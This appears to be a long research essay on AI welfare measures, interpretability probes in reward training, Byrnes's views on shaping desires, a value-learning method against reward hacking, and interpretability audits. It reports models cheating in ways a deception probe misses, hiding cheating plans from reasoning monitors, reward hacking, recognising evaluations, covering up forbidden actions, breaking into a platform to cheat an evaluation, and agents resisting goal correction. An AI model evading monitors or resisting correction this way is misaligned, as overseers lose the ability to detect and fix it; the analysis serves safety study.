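Developers can train a model to change its result on a welfare measure. If researchers treat expressions of distress as evidence of low welfare, further training can make the model express more distress or none. Training on about 600 questions and answers that asserted consciousness shifted one model's preferences on 20 other subjects, including shutdown and privacy. Researchers can also influence the result by choosing indicators the model already meets, such as describing its feelings, or ones it can't meet, such as reacting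 to bodily injury.

Internal measures have the same problem. Xiao and colleagues cite Arora and colleagues (2024), who found that a search for directions with strong causal effects can succeed even for control tasks unrelated to the concept of interest. Agreement between several measures is also weaker evidence than it would be in an animal, because training can change all of them at once.

When other measures are wrong, their effects in the outside world eventually reveal the error. For example, Michigan's unemployment agency used a program that wrongly accused more than 34,000 people of fraud, and a lawsuit and settlement forced changes to it. Xiao and colleagues argue that nothing comparable happens when a measure of welfare is wrong.

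This last point is much weaker against claims about functional evaluations, because those claims predict behaviour. If a reading indicates that a model is about to cheat and the model doesn't, the reading was wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues reply similarly that a functional welfare state exists only to the extent that it explains what a model does. They argue that if training removes one sign of distress and changes nothing else, there was never a useful state to measure, while training that changes all the signs and the related behaviour together has changed the state itself.

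Gemma only partly passed the first two of three proposed tests. The first is whether several indicators move together, but Gemma's peaked in different settings. The second is whether the state predicts behaviour outside the setting that produced it. The frustration and desperation probes predicted rule-breaking, but rejection made Gemma no worse at correcting arithmetic errors.

The third test is for models trained to be less frustrated. Such a model might only write more calmly, which would change the conversation history it reads later. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore gave the trained models and the original the same conversation history. The trained models still had lower probe readings and misbehaved less, by 12 to 39 percentage points. However, most of them showed about the same reduction in misbehaviour after neutral conversations, so the training had changed something more general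 than their response to rejection.

The reply succeeds for claims about behaviour, with two reservations. Jhaveri and colleagues concede that researchers still choose which behaviours count, and they added some controls to the analysis of rule-breaking after starting it. A researcher who can choose the behaviour or the analysis after seeing the results can still fit the measure to the model. The reply does not answer Xiao and colleagues' original objection to claims about welfare in the moral sense.

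A convincing reading of an agent's evaluations would have to meet the following conditions:

- **It distinguishes named alternatives.** The researcher says which other goals, habits or mistakes would explain the same behaviour, and finds a situation where they predict something different.
- **It predicts new cases.** The researcher fixes the measure and the analysis first, then tests them on situations unlike those used to build the measure. The reading predicts better than the text's content or difficulty does.
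- **It follows the evaluation.** The reading changes when the same thing becomes better or worse for the agent's purposes, and stays put when only the description changes.
- **It affects what the agent does.** Changing the state changes the agent's choices, at strengths that occur in ordinary use, and by more than control directions that the researcher found with an equally thorough search. Ordinary events that move the reading have similar effects.
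- **It survives rebuilding.** Other data and other reasonable methods give much the same readings on new cases, and the researcher reports which personas it works for.
- **Its scale has a stated meaning.** A claim that things are going well, and not just better than the alternative, needs a zero point that the researcher can check.

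## Training and auditing with internal evaluations

Reliable readings of an agent's evaluations could help developers align them as well as inspect them. An aligned evaluation would have to favour what people want, including in new situations and as training continues. The CoinRun agent failed in a new situation, when the coin moved. A coding agent could handle new situations well but still lose its aversion to cheating if its developers later trained it on tasks where cheating passes the tests.

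Developers might reward a model for its internal states as well as its behaviour, or limit how far reward can change its goals. Whatever they do, they need a way to check the result.

### Putting a probe in the reward

A reward based only on behaviour is the same for an undetected lie as for an honest answer, but one that also depends on the model's activations might be lower for the lie. Suppose a coding agent can work on a bug honestly, which succeeds half the time, or fake a fix, which always passes the tests. Passing gives a reward of 1, from which the developer subtracts twice the reading of a deception probe that ranges from 0 to 1.

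| What the agent does | Average reward from tests | Probe reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Fakes the fix | 1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Fakes the fix without triggering the probe | 1 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than cheating that the probe detects, but cheating that the probe misses still gets the highest reward. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique". He wants developers to train only on a model's outputs and reserve interpretability tools for detecting misbehavior.

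Training can lower a probe's reading without changing the network's motive. For example, a probe might read only the first of two activations. If training changes them from (0.9, 0) to (0, 0.9), the reading falls to 0, but later layers can still use the information. Training can also leave the activations unchanged and teach the network a way of cheating that the probe doesn't detect. In either case, the developer can no longer rely on the probe to train or check the model.

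In experiments on language models in 2025 and 2026, some models trained against a deception probe became more honest, while others kept cheating in ways the probe missed. Keeping the model close to its original version made honesty more likely. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025 when it penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat in its reasoning. The model often kept cheating without writing the plans down.

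Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, but he defends a different version of the idea in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026). He thinks human brains already use it. His example in *Reward Function Design* is fear of spiders. Evolution could build a circuit that produces negative reward at the sight of a big spider, but not one that directly detects a spider someone merely knows is nearby. If only the sight of the spider produced negative reward, people would learn to shut their eyes. Byrnes thinks a learned predictor, which he calls a thought assessor, prevents this. It learns from visible spiders but also responds to the thought of hidden ones, which makes that thought unpleasant. He explains compassion for a distant friend similarly.

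This might avoid the objection because, in Byrnes's view, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. In his simplified model, a plan is a vector of beliefs b, desires are a vector of weights d, and the plan's score is d·b. The predictor reads b and affects the reward, but the reward changes only d. The brain updates b by learning to predict the world, which doesn't train it to hide anything from the predictor. A language model doesn't store beliefs and desires separately, so training it against a probe can change the activations the probe reads.

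A week after publishing this argument, Byrnes added a correction. An agent might already have one plan for deceiving people that triggers the probe and another that doesn't. The reward wouldn't create the second plan, but it would strengthen it if the agent happened to try it. A plan that partly evaded the probe would also earn a little more than one that didn't evade it, so the agent could reach full evasion in steps. Byrnes still considers the approach much less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, but he doesn't think it is very robust even in people, who can understand that someone is upset without this much affecting what they want.

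One reader suggested imitating the separation in a language model by applying these rewards only to the weights responsible for desires, but conceded that such weights may not exist. Even if they do, they would probably be hard to isolate, since Gemma's choices hardly changed when researchers deleted its preference vector. Another reader proposed refitting the probe continually during training, so that it would still detect information that had moved to a new direction. The model could still encode the information in a form that a simple probe can't read.

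*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends studying such methods. It acknowledges the fear that leading laboratories would use them to make models more capable and break their own auditing tools in the process. It argues that careless adoption is less likely because the laboratories' highly optimised training systems would be very hard to change. This defence is reasonable, but it depends on the methods remaining difficult to add to those systems.

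Even a reward that worked just as it does in people could go wrong. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes worries that an AI might care about the wrong set of beings. Human honesty and helpfulness may also depend on a balance of power that would not exist between people and a far more capable AI. To get anything done, an agent needs to want particular outcomes, but those wants might eventually crowd out its wish to behave well.

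### Too much shaping or too little

A developer can add a probe to change what the reward responds to, and can also control how much the reward changes the agent. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning about the world from learning what to want. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief but no new desire, whereas someone who enjoys a new activity will want to do it again. An agent has to keep learning about the world to be useful, but a developer could slow or stop the updates to its desires.

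One reason to stop these updates is that they bring an agent's desires ever closer to the reward, including any errors in it. If people's feedback is part of the reward, a sufficiently capable agent might learn to want good feedback by any means, and Byrnes imagines one that kidnaps the raters' families. But if the updates stop, the agent keeps whatever desires it happened to acquire early on. The CoinRun agent needed further updates, with coins in more places, to stop treating the wall as its goal.

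Machine learning engineers often stop training early so that a network learns the main pattern in its data without memorising the noise. Stopping early would help here only if an agent learned the intended desire before it learned the flaws in the reward. Byrnes doubts that it would learn them in that order. "Don't mislead people" is not obviously simpler than "don't get caught misleading people", since both require an idea of what others believe. He expects the agent to learn the second first, because people who catch a lie show their annoyance at once.

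Byrnes therefore looks for ways to block some updates and allow others. A developer might find the concept of human flourishing inside an agent, make it strongly desirable, and prevent any other desire from becoming comparably strong. His theory of compassion suggests a different rule, because in it the brain's predictor for social feelings learns only when other people are physically present. At other times the predictor still affects the reward but doesn't change, so people don't gradually unlearn their concern for absent friends.

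An agent could also block updates by itself, as people do when they refuse to try an addictive drug. Byrnes gives the example of a man halfway through a years-long campaign for nuclear disarmament who is offered a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. He would refuse, because taking it would end the campaign. An agent with long-term goals would have the same reason to resist changes to them. This resistance would help preserve good goals, but it would also make it harder for developers to correct bad ones. Byrnes calls the resistance a strong tendency, not a certainty, since people often welcome the ways their desires change with age.

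According to Byrnes, the main danger of too little shaping is that concepts such as flourishing are vague and change as an agent learns. Helping an unhappy religious fundamentalist lose their faith fits some associations of "flourishing" but not others. A person unsure about such a case can think about it from several angles and notice how each one feels. An agent with a fixed desire for "flourishing" has no access to those human reactions, so it might extend the concept in ways people would find absurd.

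One reader replied that Claude already reasons in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions it absorbed from text and later training. The reader also argued that much of morality comes from culture, because people lived alongside slavery for most of history without objecting. Byrnes had partly anticipated this reply. He thinks the odd cases people put to language models are less new than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Good answers to such cases are therefore only limited evidence about how a model would judge a world that had really changed.

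### Letting present values judge an update

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns selective updating into an algorithm. Before learning from a surprising experience, the agent predicts how it would change its behaviour and judges that change by its current values.

The agent has an action-value function, Q, and a network R̂ that predicts the reward for each action. (Opryshko and colleagues call this network a reward model, but it learns from the rewards the agent observes, not from human judgements.) Together they score any stretch of n steps:

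score = R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

The agent first trains on experience that contains no exploits. After that, each new experience goes through the following steps:

1. The agent acts and observes the reward. If the reward is close to the prediction, the agent stores the experience and trains as usual.
2. If the reward is surprising, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
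3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores their behaviour with the original agent's R̂ and Q.
4. If the copy that learned from the experience scores at least as well as the other, the agent stores the experience. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

In one test, the agent earns 1 point for moving a box up and loses 1 for moving it down. The full task adds a cell worth 5 points, and the agent scores most by alternating between entering that cell and moving the box down, which earns 4 points every two moves. Suppose R̂ has not been trained on the bonus and predicts 0 for the cell. By the agent's current values, this exploit then scores 0 − 1 = −1, while moving the box up twice scores 2. The copy of the agent that has learned about the bonus therefore scores worse, and the agent discards the experience.

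The copies need many training steps for this to work. A variant that compared the agent before and after a single update often failed to stop the exploit. One update hardly changes behaviour, and by the time behaviour does change, the agent's values have already shifted in favour of the exploit. Replacing the reward with a punishment also worked less well than discarding the experience, because the stored punishments stopped the copies from learning the exploit, which made the forecasts less reliable.

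Opryshko and colleagues prove that if every score is within ε of the true return, the agent rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. With ε = 3, the agent would reject an experience that lowers the return by 7 but might accept one that lowers it by 5. The guarantee assumes that the agent's present values are roughly right, and getting them right is the hard part of alignment.

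The team tested the method in four small grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. Ordinary agents learned the exploits. The modified agents never received the true reward, but they did about as well on the intended task as agents trained on it.

In the most relevant test, the shortest route to a goal crosses a forbidden cell. During initial training, a supervisor is always present and the agent loses points for every crossing. Later, the supervisor is there only half the time, and the agent loses no points for crossing unobserved. The agent's current values still rate every crossing as bad, so it rejects experiences that would teach it to cross when nobody is watching. This is close to what Byrnes thinks compassion does, though in a far simpler setting.

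The full method was often unnecessary. When the researchers removed the check and trained the agent on rewards from a frozen R̂, the agent still matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. But where R̂ contained errors, removing the check led the agent to exploit the supervisor's absences. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above any achievable return while actual performance collapsed.

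The more common defence is to penalise the agent for moving away from a known safe policy. This can fail when the best policy is very different from the safe one. In another grid world, diamonds are worth 1 point and rocks −1, but a switch makes the agent receive 10 points for each rock. In all ten runs, no penalty strength ranked the best policy above both the safe policy and the exploit of using the switch and collecting rocks.

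The robot tasks took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train with the new method. In most tests, the method relied on the true workings of the environment to score the copies, and it also succeeded with a learned model of them only in the box task. In a task where the agent waters tomatoes, stepping on a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, and the method worked only when the researchers supplied a scoring model that tracked the real tomatoes. The agent in the box task learned the exploit, as an ordinary agent does, when it had no exploit-free experience at the start.

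The method helps keep an agent's values stable whether they are good or bad, so the agent has to have good values before the method is used. If the agent in the boat race had already learned to value hitting targets, it would approve of circling back to them. An agent with bad values could also reject the experiences its developers meant as corrections.

Applying it to language models would require a way to produce scores, and a model trained with GRPO has no separate value function to provide them. A reading of the model's internal value axis might serve instead, but Jiang and colleagues shifted that axis just by training a preference for a single word.

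### What readings add to an audit

Developers mostly judge what a model values by its behaviour in tests and its self-reports, but a model can recognise a test, and training can change what it reports. Suppose two models both refuse to falsify a log and give the same self-reports. In the first, a validated preference reading is low for falsifying the log. In the second, it is high, and the activations also represent the situation as a test. The developer would have good reason to investigate the second model.

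The published examples of such audits mostly examine a model's beliefs about its situation, not its evaluation of its options. In one, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to look for thoughts about graders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes this tool, which is built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation vector into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so auditors need to confirm what they find by other means.

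During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated without mentioning it, and the researchers backed this up with independent methods. They also had AI agents investigate a model deliberately trained to be misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

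Other tools look for misconduct as it happens. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it. The paper came out two months after hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. A developer can use such a probe to detect that a model is cheating, but not to determine whether the model wants reward or is only using a trick that worked in training.

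Laboratories have begun to depend on internal readings partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team also needs to explain incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and those investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

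The team used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now favours research that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). According to Lindsey, Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

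Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its overall case for safety by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that experience with earlier models is reassuring, and that its alignment assessment makes severe, widespread and undiscovered misalignment unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

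The evaluation group METR reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

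The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test the models or the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that no conclusions changed. Some examples found only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
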